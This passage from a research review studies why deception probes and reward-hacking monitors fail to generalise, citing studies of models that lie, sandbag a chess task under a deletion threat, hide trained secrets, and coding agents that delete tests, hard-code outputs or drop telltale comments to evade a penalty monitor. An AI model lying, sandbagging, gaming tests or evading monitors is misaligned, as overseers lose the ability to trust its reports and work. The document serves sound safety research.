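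Some spontaneous lies may therefore be labelling errors, which matter more when real lies are rare. Suppose a judge model catches every lie but also calls 5% of truthful responses deceptive. If a model lies in 95% of its instructed responses, almost all the responses labelled as lies are real lies. If it lies in 10% of its uninstructed responses, nearly a third of those labelled as lies are truthful.

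### Instructed and spontaneous lies inside the network

Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compared the two kinds of lie in Llama-3.1-70B. Every prompt stated a true fact. For instructed lies, Luikham told the model to fabricate something or omit the fact. For spontaneous lies, Luikham gave the model an incentive but no instruction to lie, and a judge model sorted the responses into fabrications, omissions and honest answers. The direction for each kind of lie is the difference between the mean hidden states of deceptive and honest responses.

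The cosine between two directions is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular. The cosine between the instructed and spontaneous directions was 0.519 for fabrication and 0.435 for omission, compared with 0.011 by chance. Instructed and spontaneous lies therefore share part of their representation.

A detector trained on instructed lies can miss many spontaneous ones even when the directions for the two kinds of lie have a cosine of 0.5. Suppose spontaneous lies are 3 standard deviations from honest answers along their own direction, and the spread is the same in all directions. Along the direction for instructed lies, they are only 1.5 standard deviations away, so the AUROC falls from 0.98 to 0.86, and recall at a 1% false positive rate falls from 75% to 20%.

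Luikham also trained probes on one kind of lie and tested them on the other. The AUROCs below are for probes that separate lies from honest answers. The last three columns show the share of fabrications, omissions and honest answers that a second, three-way classifier identified correctly.

| Trained on | Tested on | AUROC | Fabrications | Omissions | Honest answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed | Instructed | 1.000 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
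| Spontaneous | Instructed | 0.999 | 100% | 92% | 94% |
| Spontaneous | Spontaneous | 0.981 | 92.5% | 77.1% | 94.5% |
| Instructed | Spontaneous | 0.918 | 16.4% | 39.3% | 99.5% |

Training on spontaneous lies is clearly better than training on instructed ones. The classifier trained on instructed lies misclassified most spontaneous lies, but its near-perfect record on honest answers would make it look safe to use. Luikham suggests that spontaneous lies leave subtler traces, so a probe that can detect them also detects the more obvious traces of instructed lies. The judge's noisier labels may also have kept the probe from relying on features peculiar to one setting.

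A simpler explanation is that instructed lies are easier to detect from any direction. The cosine is the same both ways, but instructed lies may be farther from honest answers than other lies are. If they are 8 standard deviations away, a probe at a cosine of 0.5 still measures a distance of 4, which gives an AUROC of 0.998.

The AUROC of 0.918 is also much higher than the 0.53–0.72 that Hollinsworth and colleagues measured on spontaneous lies. Luikham didn't pair each lie with an honest answer to the same prompt, so the probe could have scored higher by recognising scenarios in which the model tends to lie. That probably helped only a little, because a probe trained on the hidden state at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, had an AUROC of only 0.604. The lies in Luikham's scenarios may instead have been more blatant.

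Steering gives some evidence that instructed and spontaneous lies don't have entirely separate mechanisms, even though a detector trained on one can miss the other. Luikham subtracted a fabrication direction from the model's hidden states in scenarios where it had spontaneously fabricated an answer. The direction from instructed lies made 97% of the answers honest and the one from spontaneous lies 86%, compared with an average of 35% for random directions. The sample was small (the percentages fit 28 and 25 out of 29 scenarios).

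### Training on half of the lie types

Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, tested transfer across a wider range of lies. They built 12 settings that pressured a model to say something false, and collected about 200,000 labelled examples from eight model families. They first recorded the model's answer to each question in a neutral setting, then asked again under pressure and checked whether the two answers contradicted each other. GPT-5 then judged the candidate lies, with access to the correct answers.

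In one of the sandbagging settings, a model must find a chess move that leads to mate in two. When the prompt threatens to delete the model if its rating exceeds 1200, it picks the wrong move and then stands by it. Another setting tests whether a model explains its answers truthfully. The prompt contains several worked questions in which a star marks the correct option, then a question in which the star marks a wrong option. The model picks the starred option and gives a reason that never mentions the star.

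The team then fine-tuned models from Google's Gemma-3 family to answer "Did you lie?", using half of the lie types for training and the other half for testing. The AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types used in training, but stayed at 0.70–0.75 on the others, barely above what the same models achieved without fine-tuning. More varied training data didn't help. Most of the improvement came within the first 400 examples, and further training did not eliminate the difference between the two groups of lie types.

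Transfer between settings depended on how similar they looked. Training on one form of sycophancy helped detectors catch other forms, and training on false denials of ability in one task helped them catch sandbagging in chess. Detectors trained on other types of lie almost never detected sandbagging, and training on factual lies didn't transfer to roleplay. Similarly, training anomaly detectors on labelled shirts improved their detection of coats but not of trousers.

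### Whether a labelled lie is a lie

Hopkins and colleagues offer three explanations for the failure, and all of them raise the possibility that some labelled lies weren't lies.

The model may have no information about why it gave its answer. In the star example, one process picks the starred option and another writes a justification from the content of the question. If the second process has no information about the first, the model is making up a plausible reason, not hiding the real one. Training it to report the lie then can't work, because the label refers to a fact the model can't access. In support of this, Hopkins and colleagues note that models did better when asked whether "the AI in this conversation" had lied than when asked about themselves. In the simplest version, though, the two questions also differed in format. The one about the model itself allowed only a one-letter answer,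 while the other asked for a written analysis first.

A false answer may also be a reflex. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, compare kinds of deception in animals and people. A stick insect's body misleads predators, and the insect can't stop it from doing so. An opossum plays dead only when it feels threatened, but does so by instinct. A poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will believe, and would play differently against someone likely to call. To tell a habit from a plan, an experimenter has to change what the target seems to believe and see whether the behaviour changes. A dog that whines at the door just to get into the garden, and carries on when its owner is plainly sceptical, has probably learned a habit. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably not trying to make Alice believe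 anything either.

Smith and colleagues argue that developers can measure a habit such as flattery from a model's behaviour and reduce it with ordinary training. A model that deceives strategically might work against both. The two therefore come close to being mechanistically different failures, but a label that records only whether a statement was false does not distinguish them. Smith and colleagues also argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, so nobody can test whether a detector would work on it.

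The prompt may also change what the model believes. A model told to act as a company's spokesperson may deny that contamination caused a product recall. It may be lying, playing a character who denies it, or treating the denial as true in that context. In all three cases, the denial contradicts the model's answer to a neutral prompt, so a detector trained on labels based on that contradiction may learn to recognise a change of context.

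Hopkins and colleagues had evidence that their labels were unreliable, since about 25% changed when GPT-5 reviewed them. The figure was 46% for self-sycophancy, which tests whether a model judges a statement differently when the prompt presents it as the model's own. The original sycophancy labels counted any switch towards the user's opinion as a lie, but adding an opinion to a prompt sometimes changes the answer at random, in either direction.

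Random labelling errors can't explain most of the transfer failure, because they would also have lowered the score on the trained types, which was 0.95. Systematic errors could explain it. If every "lie" in one setting is really a habit of agreeing, a detector can learn to recognize that habit almost perfectly without learning to detect lying.

One response is to drop intent from the label and record only whether a model said something it believes is false. Commenting on Google DeepMind's summary of the paper by Smith and colleagues, another lie-detection researcher argued that for many factual statements, experiments can establish whether a model believes them. Dropping intent removes the need to tell reflexes from plans, but the prompt can still change what the model believes. Another commenter doubted that the difference between deceiving and playing a deceiver means much for a language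 model. The commenter argued that it matters more for safety whether the model would drop the role when the stakes became high.

### Detectors that learned the model or the wording

A detector can also succeed on a lie dataset without detecting lies. In *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues trained probes to detect sandbagging from embeddings of honest and deceptive text. Recall was 89% when the test mixed responses from different models, but 2% when the honest and deceptive responses came from the same model. The probes had learned to identify which model wrote the text, and could even separate one model's honest responses from another's.

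The same study found a related problem with a trusted model that rated how suspicious each response was. Its ratings partly tracked whether the answer was wrong. A different method, which checks whether a model's answers are consistent across contexts, had a recall of 67% at a 5% false positive rate. The signal therefore exists, but the probes had learned an easier one. Lin and colleagues recommend comparing responses from the same model and testing every detector on pairs of honest responses, where it should find no difference.

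Wording can mislead a detector in the same way, and false denials of knowledge are a good way to test this. In one part of Liars' Bench, a collection of more than 70,000 true and false responses, researchers asked models whether they knew the answers to hazardous questions. Llama-3.3-70B replied "I do not know the answer." to 190 of them. Of these replies, 78 were lies and 112 were honest, so a detector can't tell them apart by their wording.

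Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, examined how detectors behave on this dataset. Checking only whether a reply denies knowledge gives an AUROC of 0.916, because 125 of the 139 lies are denials and most of the honest replies are not. One of the benchmark's own probes had an AUROC of only 0.12. A probe trained the same way on a middle layer was good at ranking lies above honest replies, but at its normal threshold it flagged none of the lies.

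Al Zami and colleagues then tried directions based on roleplay, computed from the difference between a model's hidden states when it plays a deceptive character and when it plays an honest one. These directions worked on many other lies, but on Llama they did no better than random directions for the identical denials, because they mostly responded to the words of a denial.

A direction based on knowledge did better. The team wrote the same denial after questions the model can answer and questions nobody can answer, then subtracted one group's mean hidden state from the other's. The resulting direction separated lies from identical honest denials clearly on two models, narrowly on a third and not at all on the fourth. It needs no labelled lies, but it applies only to lies about what a model knows. Some of its other results also depended on the benchmark's wording. On every model, even the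 best of six detectors caught less than half of the lies when the team set the threshold to flag 1% of honest answers.

### Models trained to hide a belief

*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) surveyed seven families of models trained to have a secret and deny it, and found limited evidence that the models hold the beliefs they supposedly lie about. This training is meant to make clear what a model believes, but a model trained to say that the sky is green may have come to believe it, or may have learned only to produce the sentence.

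Cooney, Africa and Irving of the UK AI Security Institute trained 13 new models. To check the models' beliefs, they kept only lies where the model's written reasoning showed the hidden belief, and they tested some of the models on tasks unlike the training data. One model believes that the user is a woman but denies knowing the user's gender. When asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it uses the feminine form of the verb. The gender models built on Qwen 3.5 used the intended gender in 60% of such tests, and those built on Qwen 3.6 did so in 78%. The models trained to underperform at mathematics reasoned about doing so on 94% of new problems.

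The team then compared detectors on these trained lies and on lies induced by a prompt. Balanced accuracy averages the share of lies that a detector flags and the share of honest answers that it leaves unflagged, so guessing gives 0.5. The table shows medians.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the response | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
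| Probe on the reply to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Classifier on replies to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

Across 31 models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters, detectors did better at identifying prompted lies in more capable models. For trained lies, two of the three detectors performed close to chance at the chosen threshold. The AUROCs were better, so part of the problem was that the threshold had been set on ordinary conversations.

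Cooney and colleagues also gave the original, untrained models a prompt describing the gender secret. The probe on the response and the unrelated-questions classifier were already near chance on these prompted models, so those two detectors failed because of the kind of lie. The probe on the reply to "did you lie?" kept a balanced accuracy of 0.85, which suggests that training caused its later drop. Two detectors with similar drops in accuracy may therefore need different fixes.

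A judge model that read the written reasoning had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained lies. This score is partly an artefact of selection, because the team had removed every lie whose reasoning didn't reveal what the lying model believed.

### The case for broad detectors

Some detectors work across many kinds of lie. In the study by Hopkins and colleagues, Qwen3-235B had an AUROC of 0.98–0.99 with a simple prompt and no training, while Gemma-3-27B ranged from 0.46 to 0.80 and smaller models were near chance. Large models may therefore have a usable general notion of lying, which fine-tuning on a few settings doesn't improve. But the labels came from another language model that read the same conversations, so some of this score may reflect two models applying similar standards. A detector that only reads the text also can't tell identical denials apart. According to Al Zami and colleagues,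 a judge model was the strongest detector on Liars' Bench overall but couldn't detect the lies about hazardous knowledge.

A model's judgement of its own conversation can add information that an outside reader lacks. EleutherAI, a research group, was one of 19 teams in Aletheia's Quest, a competition to detect lies by models from three families. Al Zami and colleagues report that the winning entry among those that used a model's internals scored the suspect model's own judgement of its transcript.

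In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) provide the strongest evidence for a broad probe. They trained probes on 163,016 transcripts from 28 families of falsehood. To avoid disputes about intent, they labelled only statements that contradict something earlier in the transcript. In a typical example, a model gives a wrong answer and then says "Yes" when asked "Did you answer accurately?" They estimate that fewer than 1% of the labels are wrong.

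They then tested the probes on falsehoods that a reader can't identify from the transcript alone. In one test, a model gave the same answer to an exam question ten times out of ten, then changed it after seeing a hint. The best probes were close to perfect on larger models. In a second test, Chinese models answered politically sensitive questions, and the AUROC was at least 0.98 on all but the smallest model. That test kept only answers that a judge model rated as clearly truthful or clearly deceptive, so it left out the half-truths that make spontaneous lies hard to detect.

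The probes also worked on most models that deny a hidden goal. Seven of the eight models in this test came from Cooney and colleagues. The AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.997 for five models, 0.81 and 0.83 for the two with a gender secret, and 0.63 for the one that underperforms at mathematics. These scores are much higher than those of the earlier detectors, though the questions differed somewhat. Most of the information was also available without a probe. The model's own probability of answering "No" to "Did you respond truthfully?" gave a median AUROC of 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the probes.

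These results don't necessarily contradict the finding that more varied training data doesn't help, because the two experiments differed in method and data. Hopkins and colleagues fine-tuned a model on about 5,000 examples per group of settings, while Hollinsworth and colleagues trained separate probes on far more data with cleaner labels. The probes kept getting better at detecting agents pursuing a hidden task as the training set grew to 153,000 examples. Every smaller training set drew equally on all 28 families, so the improvement came from more examples rather than more kinds of lie. The agents also had instructions to pursue the hidden task, so this experiment too leaves spontaneous deception largely untested.

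Another test shows that a lie label can depend on context. The team trained a model to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud provider and deny doing so, but to behave normally with customers on the free tier. The probe caught 94% of the false denials to business customers, at a 2% false positive rate, but flagged only 2% of the same denials to free customers. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model in some sense doesn't believe it has the goal when it talks to a free customer. If so, its denials to free customers are honest, and a label based on its training would wrongly mark them as lies.

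They give a similar explanation for the low score on the mathematics model. The AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the hidden behaviour, so the model may not have believed it had the goal until then. Yet Cooney and colleagues had found that this type of model reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new problems, and Hollinsworth and colleagues kept only lies whose written reasoning a monitor had flagged. The written reasoning supports the lie label but the probe's low score counts against it, and without an independent measure of belief, it's hard to tell whether the probe missed these lies or the label was wrong.

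## Coding agents that cheat on tests

Cheating on a programming test is often easier to prove than lying, because it leaves evidence in the files. A coding agent writes a program, runs tests on it and revises it until they pass. If it can't find a solution, it may edit or delete the failing tests, make the program print the expected answers (hard-coding), or add a branch that recognises particular test inputs (special-casing). Researchers call this reward hacking, because the agent earns the reward for passing without doing the task.

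The label "tests passed" covers these shortcuts as well as genuine solutions, so it has the same weakness as the readings in the measurement-tampering datasets. "Tests failed" covers both honest programs with a bug and failed attempts to cheat. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained the same monitors on two labels, one marking every attempt to cheat and the other marking only successful cheating. On problems where the agent could edit the tests, most monitors trained on the label for successful cheating scored attempts to cheat lower than honest runs.

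### One failed attempt under two labels

The agent, Qwen3-8B, had up to three turns to make the visible tests pass on each programming-contest problem. It could edit both its solution and the test file in the editable version, but only its solution in the read-only version. Another 12 tests per problem were hidden from it. A judge model, GPT-5.4, then compared the original and final files, checked the test results and decided whether the final files contained a shortcut.

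Let $A$ be the event that the files contain a shortcut, and $G$ the event that the run passes the visible tests but fails the hidden ones. The two labels are

$$y_{\text{attempt}} = \mathbf{1}[A], \qquad y_{\text{success}} = \mathbf{1}[A]\,\mathbf{1}[G]$$

Suppose the visible test file has three cases and the agent's program fails two of them. The agent deletes one of the failing cases and submits. The other still fails, so the run fails. The attempt label is 1 because the agent tampered with the tests, but the success label is 0, as it would be if the agent had submitted the same program and left the tests alone. If the agent had deleted both failing cases, both labels would be 1.

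| Run | Visible tests | Hidden tests | Attempt label | Success label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest program with a bug | Fail | Fail | 0 | 0 |
| Deletes one of two failing cases | Fail | Fail | 1 | 0 |
| Deletes both failing cases | Pass | Fail | 1 | 1 |
| Correct program that also special-cases an example | Pass | Pass | 1 | 0 |

The success label requires the judge to find a shortcut, so it doesn't depend on outcomes alone. A label based only on test results would also count an honest program that passes the visible tests but fails on a hidden edge case.

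### Comparing runs on the same problem

The dataset has 173,561 runs. Jiang and colleagues trained on 133,009 runs from 375 problems and tested on 40,552 runs from 315 other problems. GPT-5.4 judged most of the runs. The team labelled the remaining 36,661 honest by rule, because those runs had failed the visible tests without changing the tests. When the team checked 901 of these runs, they found five shortcuts.

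| Test set | Runs | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editable tests | 15,200 | 2,478 | 333 |
| Read-only tests | 25,352 | 5,466 | 4,304 |

Three problems account for 80% of the successes with editable tests. A monitor that merely recognised those problems would have a high pooled AUROC, just as a score based on task difficulty did for the two Django tasks. Jiang and colleagues therefore compute the AUROC separately for each problem that has both positive and negative runs, then average over problems. After training on success labels, CodeBERT, a small language model for code, detected successes with a pooled AUROC of 0.93, but an average of only 0.74 within problems.

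### Monitors that score cheating as safe

Four of the monitors read Qwen3-8B's hidden states. The averaging monitor adds up the scores of logistic probes on hidden states that are either averaged over the agent's last turn or taken from the end of that turn. The top-token monitor scores every token and averages the eight highest scores. The re-reading monitor passes the finished files through the model again. The honesty-question monitor does the same but adds the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and the answer "Yes", then reads the hidden state at the end of that answer.

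The table gives AUROCs within problems for editable tests.

| Monitor | Attempts, trained on attempts | Attempts, trained on successes | Successes, trained on successes | Successes, trained on attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 0.962 | 0.303 | 0.987 | 0.752 |
| Top-token | 0.981 | 0.650 | 0.968 | 0.721 |
| Re-reading | 0.998 | 0.133 | 0.927 | 0.819 |
| Honesty question | 0.990 | 0.149 | 0.882 | 0.815 |

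Monitors trained on successes detect successes well, with AUROCs of 0.882–0.987, so a developer who tested them only on that label would see no problem. On attempts, their AUROCs are 0.133–0.650. At 0.133, a random attempt to cheat scores lower than a random run without a shortcut on the same problem about 87% of the time. The two-type example had the same reversal for the B failures on the opposite side of the successes.

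A perfect monitor trained on success labels wouldn't score an attempted exploit below an honest run, because an honest run has zero probability of being a successful exploit. The reversal must come from something else that the monitors learned to use.

Monitors trained on cheating attempts do worse on successful cheating, with AUROCs of 0.721–0.819, at least partly because they give high scores to failed attempts, which count as negatives in that test. This is easy to fix by checking whether each run passed the visible tests. Among passing runs, the same monitors separated cheating from honest solutions with AUROCs of 0.91–0.99, although only 17 problems had both kinds of solution. There is no equally easy way to find the failed attempts that a monitor trained on successes misses.

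### Testing whether the label is responsible

The comparison above has a flaw. In the training data, 97.6% of the successes came from read-only problems, where the agent couldn't edit tests. The monitors trained on successes therefore had few positive examples that included test edits, so the result could be due to the kind of example rather than the label.

To check this, Jiang and colleagues retrained two of the monitors on runs with editable tests alone. Those runs contained 11,003 attempts but only 294 successes, so the researchers also trained on a sample of 294 attempts from the same problems. The table shows how well each version ranks attempts.

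| Positive examples in training | Averaging | Honesty question |
|---|---|---|
| All 11,003 attempts | 0.983 | 0.992 |
| 294 attempts | 0.941 | 0.990 |
| 294 successes | 0.435 | 0.177 |
| 294 successes, with failed attempts removed from the negatives | 0.509 | 0.648 |
| All runs that pass the visible tests | 0.354 | 0.128 |

With the same number of positives from the same problems, attempt labels give 0.94 and 0.99, while success labels give 0.44 and 0.18. This is strong evidence that the choice of label causes the difference.

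Removing failed attempts from the negatives helps only partly, so labeling failed cheating as honest explains only part of the harm. Failed attempts may also look different from successful ones. In about 30% of the shortcuts with editable tests, the agent emptied or gutted the test file and wrote no solution, whereas a successful exploit needs files that run and report a pass.

Another part of the explanation may be that the monitors trained on successes partly learned to recognise passing. As the last row of the table shows, a monitor trained only to recognise passing runs also ranks attempts below other runs. Jiang and colleagues argue that this can't be the whole explanation, because the monitors trained on successes had also learned something about cheating. Among passing runs, they separated cheating from honest solutions with AUROCs of 0.85 and 0.93, compared with 0.45 and 0.71 for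 the monitors trained on passing.

At first, a length filter kept the judge from seeing runs in which the agent emptied the test file and wrote no solution, so these runs were mislabelled as honest. The averaging monitor trained on those labels ranked such runs below honest failures, with an AUROC of 0.16. The honesty-question monitor scored 0.20, but the top-token monitor still reached 0.80. Judging all the skipped runs, including other kinds, added 8,413 shortcuts to the dataset. After retraining, every monitor detected the added shortcuts almost perfectly.

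The main result also holds for Llama-3.1-8B with editable tests. Monitors trained on successes score 0.45–0.70 at ranking attempts, while those trained on attempts score 0.84–0.995.

### A smaller gap when the tests are read-only

The choice of label matters much less when the tests are read-only. Among runs that failed the visible tests, attempt labels raised the AUROC of the averaging, re-reading and honesty-question monitors by 0.05–0.15. The top-token monitor scored 0.99 with either label.

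About 79% of attempts succeeded when the tests were read-only, compared with 13% when the agent could edit them, so the two labels agree far more often. The failures probably look more like the successes too. A program that prints five memorised answers and gets one wrong contains almost the same code as one that gets all five right. Success labels can therefore be good enough for training if most attempts succeed and the failures look like the successes, but a developer can't confirm either condition without labelling some failed attempts.

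### What the attempt label leaves open

Both models are small, and each run had at most three turns of 600 tokens. The prompts also encouraged cheating. They told the agent to make the tests pass "by any means necessary", and the read-only prompt stated that printing the expected outputs was acceptable, so the agent was arguably following instructions. When Jiang and colleagues removed this wording, shortcuts fell from 22% to 0.9% of runs with read-only tests but stayed at about 20% with editable tests, where the prompt still allowed the agent to rewrite both files. At thresholds that gave 1% false positives on the original test set, the monitors trained on attempts caught 70–87% of the 37 remaining shortcuts with read-only tests and 76–96% of those with editable tests.

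The judge also received some of the evidence that simple monitors use, in the form of an automatic comparison of the original and final test files. A classifier given only 15 features of that comparison had an AUROC of 0.988 on editable tests, and checking only whether the test file had changed gave 0.920. The very high scores may partly reflect monitors learning the judge's criteria. This affects the comparison of labels less, because both labels use the same judgement about whether a shortcut is present.

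A human annotator, with help from a language model, agreed with the labels on 97% of 305 runs. Five of the nine disagreements were test edits that the annotator didn't consider shortcuts. The final files don't show whether an emptied test file was an attempt to remove the tests or a botched answer, or whether an agent tampered with a test and later restored it. Of the read-only cheating solutions, 93% had a comment naming the shortcut, so deliberately hidden cheating would be harder to detect.

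The attempt label still merges different kinds of cheating. The classifier that compares test files does no better than chance on read-only problems (AUROC 0.5), yet it averages 0.816 over all problems. Hidden-state monitors can have a similar gap when trained on only one kind of cheating. After training only on editable tests, a monitor that learns how much weight to give each token scored 0.990 on editable tests but 0.671 on read-only ones. After training on both kinds under the same label, it scored 0.974 on editable tests and 0.997 on read-only ones. With plenty of examples of each, it could detect both test editing and hard-coding well without separate labels.

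Pooled recall can hide differences between kinds of shortcuts. At a 1% false positive rate, the top-token monitor caught 92% of all shortcuts but 71% of those where the agent could edit the tests. A combined monitor that also used simple features of the final files caught 99% of all shortcuts and 98% of those with editable tests.

Jiang and colleagues also used monitor scores as a penalty in reinforcement learning. Strong penalties reduced cheating from 82–91% of passing solutions to 1–5%. A penalty based on a simple word classifier stopped working as the agent dropped the comments that revealed its cheating, and the classifier's AUROC on the agent's passing solutions fell from 0.96 to 0.14.

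### What hidden tests miss

Many benchmarks detect cheating without training a monitor, often by looking for programs that pass the visible tests but fail hidden ones. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth et al., 2026) gives agents 30 large tasks, such as building a database or a compiler. The visible tests check features one at a time, and the hidden tests check features used together. The benchmark measures reward hacking as the difference between the two pass rates.

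An agent that was supposed to build a C compiler stored the expected outputs of the visible tests in a 2,900-line lookup table. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. An earlier attempt in the same run was a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the search procedure selected the lookup table because of its higher visible score.

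On the database task, one program passed all the visible tests and 35% of the hidden ones. The agent had written separate code for each kind of query, and the pieces couldn't pass information to one another. Zhao and colleagues don't consider this deliberate, and they found deliberate exploits rare. A large gap between visible and hidden pass rates therefore more often reflects poor design than an attempt to cheat.

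In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) found the same ambiguity in shorter programs. They tested three commercial coding agents on 154 contest problems and reviewed suspicious solutions by hand. Fourteen solutions passed the visible tests and failed a hidden one. Seven were reward hacks, three were rough heuristics, and four were honest programs that were too slow or missed an edge case.

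Three heuristic solutions by Claude Code passed every visible and hidden test without solving the general problem. On problems with clear specifications, at least two of its three attempts at hard-coding failed even the visible tests, so a search limited to passing programs would have missed them.

### What file checks miss

Software can also check whether the agent changed the test file. This works well for one kind of cheating and not at all for others. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with an arithmetic puzzle in which the model has to combine given numbers to reach a target. The model can edit both the file that contains the puzzle and the file that contains the test.

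Two Qwen2.5 models learned to cheat in different ways. In nearly all of its cheating runs, the 7-billion-parameter model rewrote the test so that it always passed. The 3-billion-parameter model changed the target number in the puzzle instead and never edited the test file. A check on the test file would therefore catch nearly all of the larger model's cheating but none of the smaller model's.

The larger model's cheating also shows the risk of filtering training data by outcome. Khalifa and colleagues had another model write example solutions and kept the 15,599 that passed the test, about 1.2% of which were cheats. The 7-billion-parameter model hadn't learned to cheat from reinforcement learning alone, but when it trained on these examples before reinforcement learning, it ended up cheating on 96% of problems.

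File checks can also produce false alarms. In several runs that Gabor and colleagues examined, Gemini deleted the test file after writing a correct solution, probably because it had learned in training to tidy up. They class this as undesirable behaviour but not reward hacking, because it didn't help the agent pass.

### What judge models miss

Judge models can look for any kind of shortcut, including shortcuts in programs that fail. On the *EvilGenie* problems with clear specifications, GPT-5 missed no known case of cheating and wrongly flagged one solution. But there were only 12 confirmed cases, and nobody fully reviewed the solutions that every method had passed as honest.

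Cheating is harder to detect in larger projects. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered tests to contradict the task description and told agents to follow the description, so agents could pass only by cheating. Judge models caught 86–89% of the cheating on contest problems but 42–65% on tasks from real software projects.

In one missed case, the task was to stop Django from using outdated names for two database settings, but the altered test required an outdated name to take priority. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote code that satisfied the test and justified it as backward compatibility, and the judge accepted that explanation. On another benchmark, which sorts reward hacks into 54 categories, models found hacks that depend on the meaning of the code much harder to detect than syntactic ones (*Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*,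 2026).

### Counting attempts that earn nothing

Impossible tests don't need a judge, but they count only successful cheating, so an agent that tries to cheat and fails gets the same label as one that refuses to cheat. The label can also overstate misconduct, because Gabor and colleagues point out that correcting a faulty test is arguably helpful, even when the instructions forbid it.

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) plants known shortcuts in the environment so that software can flag any use of them. This method can record an attempt whether or not it succeeds, but it misses shortcuts that the designer didn't plant. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), judge models first assess whether an improvement in the score came from cheating and then classify the method. That scheme has no obvious category for a shortcut that didn't improve the score.

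The difference between attempts and successes is largest in *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which tested agents on software projects that take hours. The paper examined 1,300 runs with help from a judge model. The agent attempted a shortcut in 13.8% of them, and the submitted work contained a clear bypass of the tests in 10.2%. The benchmark's defences caught all 132 bypasses, so none earned any reward. A monitor trained on successful exploits from these runs would have no positive examples.

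A success label would also hide large differences between models. GPT-5.5 submitted a bypass in 26% of its runs and Claude Opus 4.7 in 0.5%, but both had a success rate of zero. Desai and colleagues treat their figures as lower bounds, because the audit can't find cheating that leaves no trace. *Incident-Arena* (2026) has since adopted the same division into attempts, exploits and successful exploits.

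### Repairs that work for some shortcuts

How well a safeguard prevents cheating depends on which shortcut the agent uses. Zhong and colleagues found that making the tests read-only was particularly effective for Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by editing them. Read-only tests don't stop special-casing, or programs that return an object that counts as equal to whatever the test expects. GPT-5 and o3 used a wider mix of methods. When the agents could stop and ask for human help, GPT-5's cheating rate on one set of tasks fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but the option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

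These shortcuts therefore seem to be mechanistically different failures rather than a single kind of "cheating". The programs that fail hidden tests in *SpecBench* also seem to fail through different mechanisms. Adding visible tests that combine several features reduced the gap in pass rates from 35 to 9 percentage points on the database task, but increased it by 25 points on the C compiler.

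## Robot tasks that fail in different ways

Vision-language-action models are neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction, such as "place the carrot in the bowl", into robot movements. Most plan a short sequence of movements, and the robot carries out the first few before the model makes a new plan from new camera images. The robot can fail by dropping an object, freezing, or moving without making progress, but developers usually give the whole attempt the same label, "failed". These models typically succeed in only 30–60% of attempts at unfamiliar tasks.

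In *SAFE*, Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025) trained a monitor on outcome-based labels. This single monitor reads hidden states from the robot model's last layer and covers many tasks. They tested it on three robot models, OpenVLA, π0 and π0-FAST, and kept some tasks out of the monitor's training data to see whether it would work on new ones.

### A score at every moment

The simpler version, SAFE-MLP, applies a small network $g$ to the hidden state $h_\tau$ at each moment, converts the result to a number between 0 and 1, and adds up these numbers:

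$$s_t = \sum_{\tau=1}^{t} \sigma(g(h_\tau))$$

The training loss adds up the gap between the score and its maximum, $t$, at each moment of a failed run, and adds up the scores for a successful run. Training therefore pushes the score towards $t$ in failed runs and towards 0 in successful ones. The other version, SAFE-LSTM, uses a small network with a memory of earlier moments and trains on cross-entropy at every moment.

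Conformal prediction sets the alarm threshold using the scores of past successful runs. The method considers each run as a whole, because setting the threshold one moment at a time would cause too many false alarms. If the threshold flagged 1% of the moments in successful runs, and moments were independent, 87% of successful runs with 200 moments would trigger an alarm.

Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, give the calculation in detail. They use some successful runs to compute the mean score $\mu_t$ at each moment and the spread $w_t$ around it. For each remaining successful run $j$, they find its largest excess over the mean, in units of the spread:

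$$D_j = \max_t \frac{s_t^{(j)} - \mu_t}{w_t}$$

The threshold is $\mu_t + q\,w_t$, where $q$ is large enough that a share $1-\alpha$ of these runs never cross it. If $q$ is 1.5, the threshold is 0.35 when successful runs average 0.2 with a spread of 0.1, and 0.6 when they later average 0.3 with a spread of 0.2. At most a share $\alpha$ of new successful runs will trigger an alarm, as long as they resemble the old ones. The calculation uses no failed runs, so it gives no guarantee about recall, either overall or for one kind of failure.

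The table gives AUROCs on two sets of simulated tasks, LIBERO-10 and SimplerEnv.

| Robot model and tasks | SAFE-MLP, seen | SAFE-MLP, unseen | SAFE-LSTM, seen | SAFE-LSTM, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 0.727 | 0.735 | 0.702 | 0.725 |
| π0-FAST, LIBERO-10 | 0.901 | 0.804 | 0.930 | 0.845 |
| π0, LIBERO-10 | 0.735 | 0.733 | 0.770 | 0.711 |
| π0, SimplerEnv | 0.895 | 0.848 | 0.889 | 0.801 |
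| Average | 0.814 | 0.780 | 0.823 | 0.770 |

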